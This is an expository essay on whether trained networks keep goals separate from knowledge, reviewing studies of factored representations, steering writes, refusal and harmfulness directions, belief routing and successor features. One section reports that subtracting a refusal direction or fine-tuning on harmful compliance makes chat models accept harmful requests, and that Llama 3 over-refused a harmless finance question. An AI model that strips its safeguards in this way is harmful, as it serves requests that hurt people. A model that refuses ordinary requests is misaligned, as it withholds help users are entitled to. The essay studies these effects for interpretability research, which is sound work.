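Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which code a network learns. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict artificial sequences. Five independent random processes generated each sequence. At every step, three processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers then replaced each combination of five symbols with a single arbitrary number, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens.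 Nothing in the data indicated that token 347, for example, had five parts. The input was therefore conjunctive, like the four-neuron layer.

To predict the next token, a network must track the hidden state of each process. Each state is a point in a three-dimensional space. A joint representation of all five has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, of which 242 can vary, because probabilities must add up to one. A *factored* representation instead tracks each process in its own subspace (a set of directions reserved for it), which needs only two dimensions per process, or ten in total.

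The trained networks used close to ten dimensions. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in their activity. After training, 11 were enough, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135 by the same measure. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions needed for the five processes added up to 14, while all the data together needed 12. The five subspaces were therefore almost, but not exactly, at right angles. The factoring was already present in the table that converts each token into a vector, before any further computation.

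The main networks had only 120 dimensions per layer, too few to hold the full joint representation. But networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so the shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the outcome.

Shai and colleagues then linked the processes in a chain, so that each depended on the outputs of those before it. The networks still learned a factored representation. Factoring loses no information in this case, because the belief about each process can be updated separately once the token is known.

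They also tested a case where factoring does lose information. They replaced each token with a random one at a fixed probability. An unexpected token may then be noise, in which case it carries no evidence about any of the five processes. This possibility makes the network's beliefs about the processes correlated.

If we treat the four-neuron layer's outputs as probabilities, we can use it to illustrate what factoring loses here. A belief of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) means that all four states are equally likely, while (½, 0, 0, ½) means that the state is either "dock, lift working" or "kitchen, lift broken", with equal probability. Both beliefs give the kitchen a probability of one half and a broken lift a probability of one half, so separate records of the location and the lift's condition would be identical for the two beliefs.

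At every noise level, the networks first settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. Training therefore seems to favour factored representations even when they are somewhat inaccurate, though a strong enough penalty for errors can override this.

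The processes were parts of an artificial data source, not goals of the network, but the result still counts against the assumption that trained networks tangle together everything they represent. Shai and colleagues suggest that pressure to factor should be extreme in the largest models, which have far more to represent in a limited number of dimensions, but they haven't tested this.

### Parts that influence each other

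What a system pursues affects what it looks at, and what it finds affects what it does next, so its goal and its knowledge are not independent processes. *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, extends the theory to such cases. Its experiments use pairs of simulated agents in which each agent's output is the other's next input.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer of such a pair doesn't need a joint representation if it sees every signal between the agents and its initial beliefs about them are uncorrelated. Each agent's hidden state then depends only on its own past inputs and outputs, all of which the observer has seen.

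Transformers trained on these sequences did represent the two agents in separate subspaces. To check this, the researchers replaced the network's current belief in one agent's subspace with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions then moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the altered belief would predict. This is independent writing in the full sense, but the intervention did not work for every kind of process they tried.

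In another set of simulations, an ideal observer needed 8 dimensions when it saw everything and about 22 when it saw only one agent's actions. The trained networks showed the same trend less sharply, averaging 16 dimensions in the first case and 27 in the second. In these experiments, then, missing information forced a joint representation, but interaction alone did not.

This matters for any network that has to work out someone else's aims. An onlooker who sees a cart turn away from the lift can't tell whether it is going to the dock, or going to the kitchen and avoiding a broken lift. If the onlooker then learns that the lift works, the dock becomes more likely. The best estimate of the cart's goal depends on the estimate of a fact, so separate records of the goal and the fact are not enough. A language model that predicts what people will write often has to make the same kind of inference.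 It may well need some conjunctive representation of other people's goals and beliefs, but that doesn't tell us how it represents any goals of its own.

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) measures the effect of keeping separate records on an artificial inference task. An observer that updated its belief about each variable separately did worse than one with a joint belief, and the gap widened as more variables interacted. With two variables, the separate records sometimes made the observer increasingly confident in a wrong answer. A recurrent network (one that feeds its own activity back into itself) matched the joint observer when all its connections were trained. A network with fixed random connections and a trained output layer did no better than the observer with separate records. So some networks, but not all, can learn to track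 interactions when doing so improves their performance on the task.

### Splitting an activation vector in two

In a real language model, nobody knows the hidden variables in advance. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, propose a way to test whether a concept has a subspace of its own. They split each activation vector into a part inside the proposed subspace and a remainder, and set four conditions:

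- *Erasure*: the remainder contains no information about the concept.
- *Encapsulation*: the part inside the subspace contains all of it.
- *Containment*: that part contains nothing else of use for predicting the next word.
- *Stability*: the remainder keeps all the other information.

Checking these conditions on ordinary text can mislead. If a corpus uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb reveals the grammatical number even after a perfect erasure. Guerner and colleagues therefore combine the concept part from one sentence with the remainder from another, which produces vectors that would never occur naturally. In an additive code, every such combination makes sense. But in the four-neuron layer, combining the goal part of one state with the remainder of another produces the defective state (½, −½, ½, ½).

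Guerner and colleagues mostly studied grammar, in models that are now old. For singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 and Llama 2, a one-dimensional subspace did rather well on three of the conditions. On a scale where 1 is ideal, it scored nearly 0.8 for erasure, about 0.8 to 0.9 for containment and about 1 for stability, but only a little over 0.5 for encapsulation. Replacing the concept part still made the models prefer the chosen verb form almost as reliably as they had originally preferred the correct one. The same method failed for grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2, which Guerner and colleagues attribute to the weakness of that model.

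Verb number is a much simpler matter than a goal. But the result does suggest that a usable write doesn't require a perfect partition.

### Orthogonal features that meet in a later layer

Even in an additive layer with its features at right angles, a write can have side effects further on. Let the cart's goal and fact have orthogonal directions again, each with a strength of 0 or 1. One unit in the next layer computes

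h = ReLU(goal + fact − 1)

This is 1 if the cart is going to the kitchen *and* the lift is broken, and 0 otherwise. Transformers pass a running vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to it. Suppose this unit adds its output along the direction of the fact, so that information about the lift becomes stronger when the cart needs it:

| Goal | Fact | h | Later reading of the fact |
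|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When both features are active, the later reading of the fact is 2. Removing the goal in the first layer doesn't change that layer's reading of the fact, because the two directions are orthogonal. But h drops to 0, and the later reading falls to 1.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define a stricter standard than orthogonality. They call two directions *representationally independent* if removing either one does not change how strongly the other is expressed at any layer considered. They measure this strength by the angle between the direction and the activation vector. They found that orthogonal directions in language models do not always meet this standard.

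Failing it doesn't mean that knowledge has been lost. In the last two rows of the table, the cart registers the broken lift with or without the kitchen goal, but more strongly with it. Any system that uses its knowledge to pursue its goals needs some units that depend on both, even a controller with a perfect goal slot, so such units are not evidence against separable goals. The effect is more serious if h is the only information later layers receive about the lift, because removing the goal then leaves them with 0 whether or not the lift works.

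It also matters in which layer one writes. The four neurons of the conjunctive code can be computed from an additive layer like this:

- neuron 00 = ReLU(1 − goal − fact)
- neuron 01 = ReLU(fact − goal)
- neuron 10 = ReLU(goal − fact)
- neuron 11 = ReLU(goal + fact − 1)

In the additive layer, a single vector can change the goal from 0 to 1 and give all four neurons their correct new values, whatever the fact is. No single vector can do this one layer later. A failed write is therefore evidence only about the layer where it was tried, and showing that a network's goal can't vary on its own would require trying the earlier layers too.

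The size of the write also matters. If the lift is working and someone sets the goal to 2 instead of 1, neuron 10 outputs 2, but neuron 11, the unit for a broken lift, also outputs 1. The fact hasn't changed, and a linear probe in the first layer still reads it correctly as 0. Strong writes can create false information later in the network even when the directions don't overlap. This is another reason for caution about experiments that push a feature to many times its normal strength.

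### Storing features and computing with them

Storing a goal and a fact doesn't by itself produce behaviour. To act on them, the network must compute new features such as "kitchen goal and broken lift". This task is called *computation in superposition*, and its theoretical limits differ from those of storage.

Shi and colleagues describe a construction published by Hänni and colleagues in 2024. It starts with many yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once, and computes the AND of every pair in one layer. Each neuron is connected to a random selection of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. The average of all the neurons connected to both the kitchen goal and the broken lift shows whether both are present. Other active features will sometimes set off a few of these neurons, but the average is still accurate if features are rare.

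No neuron in this layer stands for any one combination, so neurons can be as thoroughly mixed in a conjunctive code as in an additive one.

The number of neurons that the construction needs grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, but for a million features this factor alone is about 25 billion, as Shi and colleagues point out. The result shows what is possible in principle, but we can conclude little from it about networks of practical size.

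Adler and Shavit, also in 2024, derived a lower limit on the size of networks that must be able to compute any chosen set of pairwise ANDs, rather than all pairs at once. For a set of *m* results, the weights must contain at least on the order of *m* log *m* bits, roughly because they have to specify which features go together. A layer with *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so if the network's depth and the precision of its weights are fixed, *n* must grow at least as fast as the square root of *m*. A number of neurons proportional to log *m* is enough to store the same results. Ignoring constants, a million results need about 20 neurons for storage and about 1,000 for computation.

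A network can therefore hold far more goals and facts than it can combine using separate rules. If it has to combine very many of them, the rules will probably share neurons and weights. Changing how the cart deals with a broken lift on the way to the kitchen might then disturb an unrelated rule, even if "kitchen" and "lift" each have a clean direction.

It is less clear whether training finds such shared computations. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a toy network with 50 neurons, trained to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that this network performed better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, and took this as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the task and disappeared when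 the mixing was removed.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network on a corrected version of the task. When training minimised the squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network handled all 100. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve inputs. The researchers also copied the activity pattern of one input onto the neurons of another, and the output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but in this case it did so only when it minimised the fourth power of the error.

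A probe can also find conjunctions that the network may not use. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable one-layer networks with *random* weights make the AND of every pair of features readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. Detecting "kitchen goal and broken lift" in the cart's trained network therefore doesn't prove that training produced a conjunctive code, or that any later layer uses the combination. Finding that out requires changing the goal and checking whether the cart still takes the state of the lift into account.

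## Experiments that separate judgement from action in language models

Suppose someone alters the delivery cart's network, and the cart then drives to the charging dock instead of the kitchen. The alteration may have changed the cart's goal and left its knowledge intact, or it may have damaged the cart's map, so that it got lost on the way to the kitchen. Telling these apart requires checking what the cart still knows, such as whether it still avoids the broken lift.

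A result in which an intervention changes one function and spares another is a *dissociation*. On its own it is weak evidence of separability, because the spared function may simply be harder to damage. Switching off a tenth of the neurons at random might ruin the cart's steering and leave a simple yes-or-no record of the lift intact. A *double* dissociation adds a second intervention with the reverse effect, which general damage can't easily explain. For goals and knowledge, this means measuring both after each intervention and finding the following pattern:

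| Intervention | Cart's destination | Cart's record of the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Write the goal | Changes | Stays the same |
| Write the fact | Stays the same | Changes |

The table lists the cart's destination, not its route. We would expect changing the stored fact to change the cart's actions, since a cart that uses its knowledge will take another route once it registers that a lift is broken. Only a change of destination would count against separability.

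Tests that separate judgement from action are hard to run on language models because most of what researchers observe is some kind of action, including answers to factual questions. If an intervention leads a model to answer wrongly, it may have changed the model's knowledge or only its tendency to give certain answers.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way around this difficulty. They studied three small chat models with published weights, all trained to refuse harmful requests: Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, and Qwen2 from Alibaba. Earlier researchers had found a direction that controls refusal. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Some of these researchers assumed that the direction also represents harmfulness. Zhao and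 colleagues tested whether a model represents "this request is harmful" separately from "refuse this request".

Chat software adds a few markers after the user's request to show that the model's turn has come. The researchers recorded activation vectors at the last token of the request and at the last marker. The model has processed the whole request by either point, but when the researchers deleted the markers, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Some of the computation that leads to a refusal therefore seems to happen at the markers.

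The most useful cases were the models' mistakes. Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about finance, and the models accepted some harmful requests. The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each of two groups that the models had handled correctly, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, and checked which average the mistaken cases resembled more. The mistaken cases were mostly closer to the group that matched their harmfulness at the end of the request, but closer to the group that matched the model's response at the last marker, although in Llama 2 the latter held only in the later layers.

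Subtracting one average from the other gave a *harmfulness direction* at the end of the request and a *refusal direction* at the last marker. Their cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length one) averaged about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is around six times the typical similarity of two random directions in a layer of 4,096 neurons, but low compared with the average of 0.57 between the refusal direction and the activation vectors of refused requests.

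The harmfulness and refusal directions could have the same function despite their low overlap, and at first they seemed to. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests produced refusals in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in up to 100%.

The researchers therefore designed a *reply-inversion task*. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally a model that treats a request as harmful turns it down. In this task, it should instead reply with a word of agreement. If the two directions do different jobs, they should now push the answer in opposite ways. The results for Qwen2 were:

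| Request | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal | Tends to shift to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

In the fourth row, subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction represented harmfulness, subtracting it should have made the request seem even safer, and the answer should have stayed "No". The direction seems instead to push towards or away from words of refusal, whatever those words mean in context. Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings and in the other models.

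These results come close to a double dissociation. The harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of a request, while the refusal direction changes its response and mostly leaves the judgement unchanged. The exception is the fourth row, where the answer about harm also changes. A changed inclination to say "No" explains this better than a changed judgement. A question with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would be a cleaner test, because the two possible answers here still sound like agreeing and refusing.

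The effects are also asymmetrical. Changing the judgement changes the action too, at least in Llama 3, so the two directions are probably not representationally independent in Wollschläger and colleagues' sense. But as with the cart's route, a system with separable parts should behave this way. If a model has a settled tendency to refuse harmful requests, it will refuse a request that it has come to treat as harmful, and the tendency itself need not change. The harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in Qwen2 and Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a signal of harmfulness is sometimes not enough to cause a refusal.

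Qwen2 also seems to distinguish many sorts of harm but respond to them in much the same way. The researchers computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories of risk. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. For refusal, the corresponding figure was 0.89.

Further training can also change only the response. After the researchers fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models accepted new harmful requests, but their harmfulness readings for these requests hardly changed.

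Zhao and colleagues present their work as an existence proof. They studied models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that harmfulness and refusal may be interleaved in other ways, or that larger models may encode them differently.

### Is refusing a goal?

One objection is that refusing is a behaviour, not a goal. A system with the goal of preventing harm would refuse some requests, but it might answer others with a warning or a question. The refusal direction seems much narrower, closer to a habit of speech than to a goal. Subtracting it made Qwen2 more likely to say "Certainly" in response to a harmless request, which neither prevents nor permits harm.

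Harmfulness is only one thing a model can know about a request. An intervention that changes refusal but leaves the model's judgement of harm intact could still alter its knowledge of chemistry.

I think both points are right, and they limit what the experiment can establish about goals. They are a weaker defence of the argument from mixed neurons, because it relies on no property of goals that refusal lacks. Zhao and colleagues did not analyse individual neurons, but each of their directions is a difference between averages over an entire layer, so both very probably involve most of its neurons. If sharing neurons were enough to prevent separate change, it should have done so here. Anyone who still holds that goals can't vary separately needs a further reason that applies to goals and not to refusal.

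Harmfulness is also relevant to test because the knowing–caring distinction concerns knowledge of what people value, and avoiding harm is a large part of that. In Llama 2, many of the harmful requests that the model accepted still had readings on the harmful side, so in a modest sense the model registered the harm and helped anyway.

### Beliefs and values in one agent

A goal should guide a series of choices, and a single refusal can't show whether it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such a series in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. The model had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal cell, choosing left, right, up or down at each step. It saw the whole grid each time but had no record of its earlier moves. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions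 from 200 attempts.

To estimate how the model represented its situation, they trained probes on its activation vectors to predict its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its values with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers scores that would explain the model's choices. Each state *s* gets a value *g*(*s*), and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*g*(next state)), so actions that lead to more valuable states are more likely.

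With both estimates, one can ask how well an action fits the beliefs and values behind it. Suppose the cart's network gives a probability of 0.8 that the lift works. The values of taking the lift or the ramp are:

| | Lift works (0.8) | Lift broken (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Take the ramp | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If the cart takes the ramp, it gives up 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 by its own estimates. This loss is the *belief–action gap*. If the cart knew the lift's condition before choosing, it could expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so perfect information would be worth another 0.2. Poor action and poor information thus get separate numbers. Okcu and colleagues computed both before the model had reasoned in text, by forcing an immediate answer, and again after it had finished reasoning:

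| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Probe identifies the exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Value estimate predicts the action | 29.2% | 45.2% |

The first two rows cover all decisions, and the last two cover states that the researchers held out from fitting. After reasoning, actions fitted the estimated beliefs and values better, although the probes could read the model's position less precisely. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the better fit didn't come from the model representing its position more precisely.

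The bottom row shows that the value estimate from before reasoning was hardly better than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four possible actions. The researchers fitted the values to the model's own choices, separately before and after reasoning. An estimate that fits the choices better will usually also show a smaller gap, so part of the improvement may come from how the values were measured.

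Other results depend less on the value estimate. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced a choice, and asked the model six questions about its current state. The preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it. So the model's choice can change, and even become clearly bad, while the facts it reports stay the same. This does not mean that its goal changed, since an agent can switch to a different move while still trying to reach the same cell.

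The interventions were less conclusive. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model's choice usually followed the transplanted reasoning. But the reasoning contained claims about the grid as well as a plan, so transplanting it could have changed the model's knowledge, its intention or both. Adding a direction associated with an action to the activation vectors of the last 12 tokens produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of equal length. Replacing those vectors entirely with vectors from another decision redirected the choice in only 20.8% of cases, even in the best layer.

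A probe on the same tokens could tell quite accurately how settled the choice was. That is different from telling which action the model would choose, so it is not very surprising that the edits failed to control the action. The researchers caution that this failure applies only to the layers and edits they tried. The study adds a way to estimate beliefs and values in one system, but it has no pair of interventions that changes each without changing the other.

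### One store and two ways of reading it

Two things can be controlled separately even when they use the same store. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how language models keep a character's mistaken belief separate from the facts. The models were given short texts, such as one in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what colour the cup is.

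Steele and colleagues searched for a small subspace of the activation vector that controls the model's answer. A subspace controls the colour, for example, if copying its contents from a "red" text into a "blue" text changes the answer from blue to red. When they trained a subspace to control answers about Anna's belief, it also controlled answers about reality, and a subspace trained on reality also controlled answers about her belief. In the main tests on three open model families, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, a subspace's control over the other kind of answer was on average 87% to 95% as strong as its control over the kind it was trained on. They call the shared subspace a *value slot*.

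The separation takes place where the model processes the question, in two further subspaces called *routers*. Copying the belief router's contents from a text about a different object in a different colour made the model give the colour Anna believed the object to be in the current text. Copying the reality router's contents made it give the true colour. Each worked in every test case, and neither ever brought in the colour from the other text, so the routers selected between stored values without supplying one. Using the wrong router had at most 28% of the normal effect in any run. The two routers were close to orthogonal, with cosines of 0.19 to 0.28 between their best-aligned directions.

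To test whether the models normally use these routers, the researchers removed them from otherwise unaltered runs. In OLMo-2, the score on belief questions fell from 0.96 to 0 and the score on reality questions fell from 1 to 0.02. Removing a router from the wrong position, or removing a random subspace, had almost no effect.

The model can vary belief and reality separately, but a study of the value slot alone would have suggested otherwise, because the two share a representation there and every write affects both. A probe could also have misled researchers. In a version of Qwen2.5, a linear probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief clause or the reality clause, although the slot that controlled the answer didn't make this distinction.

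A network could in principle treat goals in the same way. The cart might store "kitchen" once, with one router that uses it as the destination and another that uses it as the coffee machine's location. But this is only a possibility, because the experiments studied a character's belief, not the model's goals. They also used simple, repetitive texts, and one secondary check of the routers failed in Qwen.

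### Moral value in grammar and price ratings

Language models do mix up some judgements. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral goodness separate from good grammar and high price. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very bad to very good, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, to the same 17 actions. Human ratings of morality and grammar in the first set were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

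In the ratings by Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between grammar and morality was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages 9.29. Its price ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with actual prices. Moral value influenced the grammar and price ratings, but bad grammar and low prices hardly affected the moral ratings. Several other open models also confused morality with grammar. The larger commercial models in the study did not, though moral value affected the price ratings of the small GPT-5.4 nano.

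This looks like interference between overlapping directions. Cho and colleagues identified directions for the three kinds of value and found that sentences' positions along them were correlated when they should not have been. Removing the moral component of the activation vectors had no reliable effect, so they reversed it instead, in one layer at a time. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. Grammar ratings improved, and the correlation of price ratings with actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

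It is a little odd that a reversal helped. If moral value affected price ratings through that layer alone, reversing the moral component there should only reverse the bias, so that models overvalued objects in sentences about bad deeds. Moral information may also reach the rating through other layers, and the reversed component may cancel some of it.

Changing one direction could reduce the leak, which we wouldn't expect if moral value and price were inseparable. The experiment isn't quite a double dissociation, because reversing the price direction had no consistent effect on price ratings. It also compares one kind of evaluation with others, and rating an action as good is not the same as being motivated to do it.

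Cho and colleagues doubt that superposition is the cause, because larger models were no less prone to the confusion. That reason seems weak, since larger models may also represent more features, and features that occur together in the training data can overlap more than chance would predict. They suggest that people use "good" for deeds, sentences and objects, so models would tend to represent the three kinds of value in related ways, which is compatible with superposition.

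The confusion also appeared in models that had only been through *pre-training*, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore doesn't require the later training that turns a model into an assistant, though that training can change how a model uses what it represents. In the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5, a subspace for beliefs that a text states outright gave good control over beliefs that the model must infer from what a character saw. Steele and colleagues found that this control fell to 47% of its full range in the assistant version, while control in the opposite direction stayed at 89%. OLMo-2's assistant version showed no such imbalance, so it may be specific to Qwen.

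### Who decides what counts as a goal

All these experiments rely on labels the researchers chose. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that nobody can label goals neutrally. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. Since one can always add another condition to a goal's description, it is hard to say where one goal ends and a more specific one begins. The paper calls this the demarcation problem.

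Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because a probe has to be trained on examples that someone has already labelled. The paper's example is a 2024 probe by Xu and Rivera, which learned to distinguish networks trained with sparse feedback from those trained with dense feedback. Its output is informative about goal-directedness only if sparse feedback is what makes a network goal-directed. A goal may also depend on things outside the network. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, the mouse may be looking for something yellow, even if an observer would say it is looking for cheese.

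The objection affects the experiments to different degrees. Refusal is fairly easy to label, and Zhao and colleagues did so by matching stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but a behaviour that can be identified this way falls short of a goal. The values that Okcu and colleagues estimated are more like goals, but they depend much more on assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning would assign values even to an agent that chose its moves at random, so we can tell whether the values describe anything only by testing how well they predict new choices.

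The way someone describes a goal can settle in advance whether it is separable from knowledge. If the cart's goal is "reach the kitchen", its record of the lift can change while the goal stays the same. If someone describes the goal as "reach the kitchen without using the broken lift", the fact that the lift is broken is part of the goal by definition, so nobody can change one without the other, however the neurons are arranged.

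Still, the results of interventions don't depend on such descriptions. If an intervention sends the cart to the dock, and the cart still answers every question about the building correctly, then something that determines where it goes has changed without changing what it can report. The problem of distinguishing goals from knowledge is at least as serious for the argument from mixed neurons, since the claim that the goal can't vary while the knowledge stays fixed also requires a way to tell the two apart. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* itself accepts that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

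The paper also gives a biological reason to doubt that a network must represent its goal explicitly. It cites a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which neurons in mice tracked the animals' progress through a task. According to the paper, the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. A network that worked this way could reliably find the kitchen without any feature for "go to the kitchen" that a researcher could read or write.

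## Policies that merge goals with facts

A network can also lack a separate goal because of what it computes, even if none of its neurons are mixed. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. The left door yields an apple with probability 0.8, the right door yields a pear with probability 0.6, and each fruit is worth 1. The agent learns only how good each door is on average, which is 0.8 for the left and 0.6 for the right. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call these numbers *action values*. Each number might have its own neuron, with no mixing.

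The agent would have learned the same two numbers if the probabilities had been 0.4 and 0.3 and each fruit had been worth 2. Nothing it stores distinguishes the two cases. If someone lowers the left value to 0.4, the agent starts opening the right door. This is the correct choice if it now believes that the left door yields an apple only 40% of the time, but also if it still expects an apple 80% of the time and now values apples at 0.5. The edit changes both belief and desire, and no other fact about the agent makes it a change to one rather than the other.

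An agent that stores the probabilities separately from the worth of each fruit can change either alone. The difference matters as soon as someone adds a third door, made of glass, with an apple in plain view behind it:

| Change to the agent | Left door | Right door | Glass door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores: apples are now worth 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Separate stores: the left door now yields an apple with probability 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
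| Action values only: the left value is now 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | No estimate |

The agent opens the right door when it has the new taste and the glass door when it has the new belief. The agent with only action values has to try the glass door to learn its value.

Merged numbers are not a defect in themselves, since a standard rational agent has them too. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the standard model, in which an agent's beliefs and the value it places on what it ultimately cares about jointly determine its utilities. The two-door agent differs because it has only the merged numbers, without separate beliefs and values. The discussion of *probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the foundations of decision theory, includes the suggestion that we can think of agents in general this way, with expected values for everything and no utility function.

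### Expected outcomes and weights

Reinforcement learning has a well-studied way to keep the ingredients apart. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed that the representation of a state should reflect which states tend to follow it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as "got an apple" and "got a pear", and assume that the reward for the step is φ · w, where w is a list of weights. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

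Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here ψ, the *successor features*, is the total amount of each feature the agent can expect from then on, with later steps counting for less. For the two doors, ψ(left) = (0.8, 0), ψ(right) = (0, 0.6) and w = (1, 1). Changing w to (0.5, 1) lowers the left door's value from 0.8 to 0.4 but does not change ψ.

Barreto and colleagues point out that when the rewards or the environment's workings change, the agent has to relearn only the relevant part. They compare the weights w to an animal's tastes, which change as it gets thirsty or hungry. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) likewise describes the weights as preferences.

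The formula does not guarantee that reading. As Barreto and colleagues note, a weight can also stand for how available something is. If half of all apples turn out to be rotten, halving the apple weight gives the right action values, even though only a fact about the apples has changed. Doubling every entry of ψ and halving every entry of w leaves all the action values the same. We can call ψ the agent's expectations only because training ties it to the fruit that actually turns up.

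### Old goals in the predictions

In longer tasks, an action's likely outcomes depend on what the agent will do next, which depends on its goals. Suppose the left door now leads to a second room with two boxes, and the agent may open only one. The red box contains an apple with probability 0.8, and the blue box contains a pear with probability 0.9. The right door still yields a pear with probability 0.6.

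An agent trained when only apples had value learns to go left and open the red box. Ignoring discounting for delay, its prediction for the left door is therefore ψ(left) = (0.8, 0). Its weights then change to w = (0, 1), so only pears count. The agent values the left door at 0 and the right door at 0.6, so it goes right, although going left and opening the blue box would yield a pear 90% of the time. If it started in the second room, it would open the blue box, provided it had tried that box in training.

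The stored prediction that the left door yields no pears was correct as long as the agent behaved as before. It depends partly on the building and partly on the agent's old goal. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) explains that the formula uses a policy's successor features to calculate that policy's value under any weights. Finding the best policy for the new weights is a different problem.

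Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing several policies, each with its own successor features, and rating each action by its highest value under any of them. If the agent also has a policy it learned earlier for pears, then ψ(left) = (0, 0.9) under that policy, and the agent goes left. They prove that the agent then does at least as well as it would under any stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the estimates. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) tests the method with deep networks and reports good policies on new tasks almost immediately. However, the guarantee is relative to the stored policies, so how well the agent pursues a new goal depends on which goals it has had before.

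### The cost of keeping goals and facts apart

An agent that plans from a model of the doors and boxes would find the blue box without such a library, but planning takes a lot of computation. With four possible moves at each step, a delivery cart that plans ten steps ahead has more than a million sequences to compare before every move. Good planning algorithms skip many of these sequences, but a trained network can produce a move in a single pass without comparing any. Such a network is called an *amortised policy* because it does the planning once, during training, and reuses the result.

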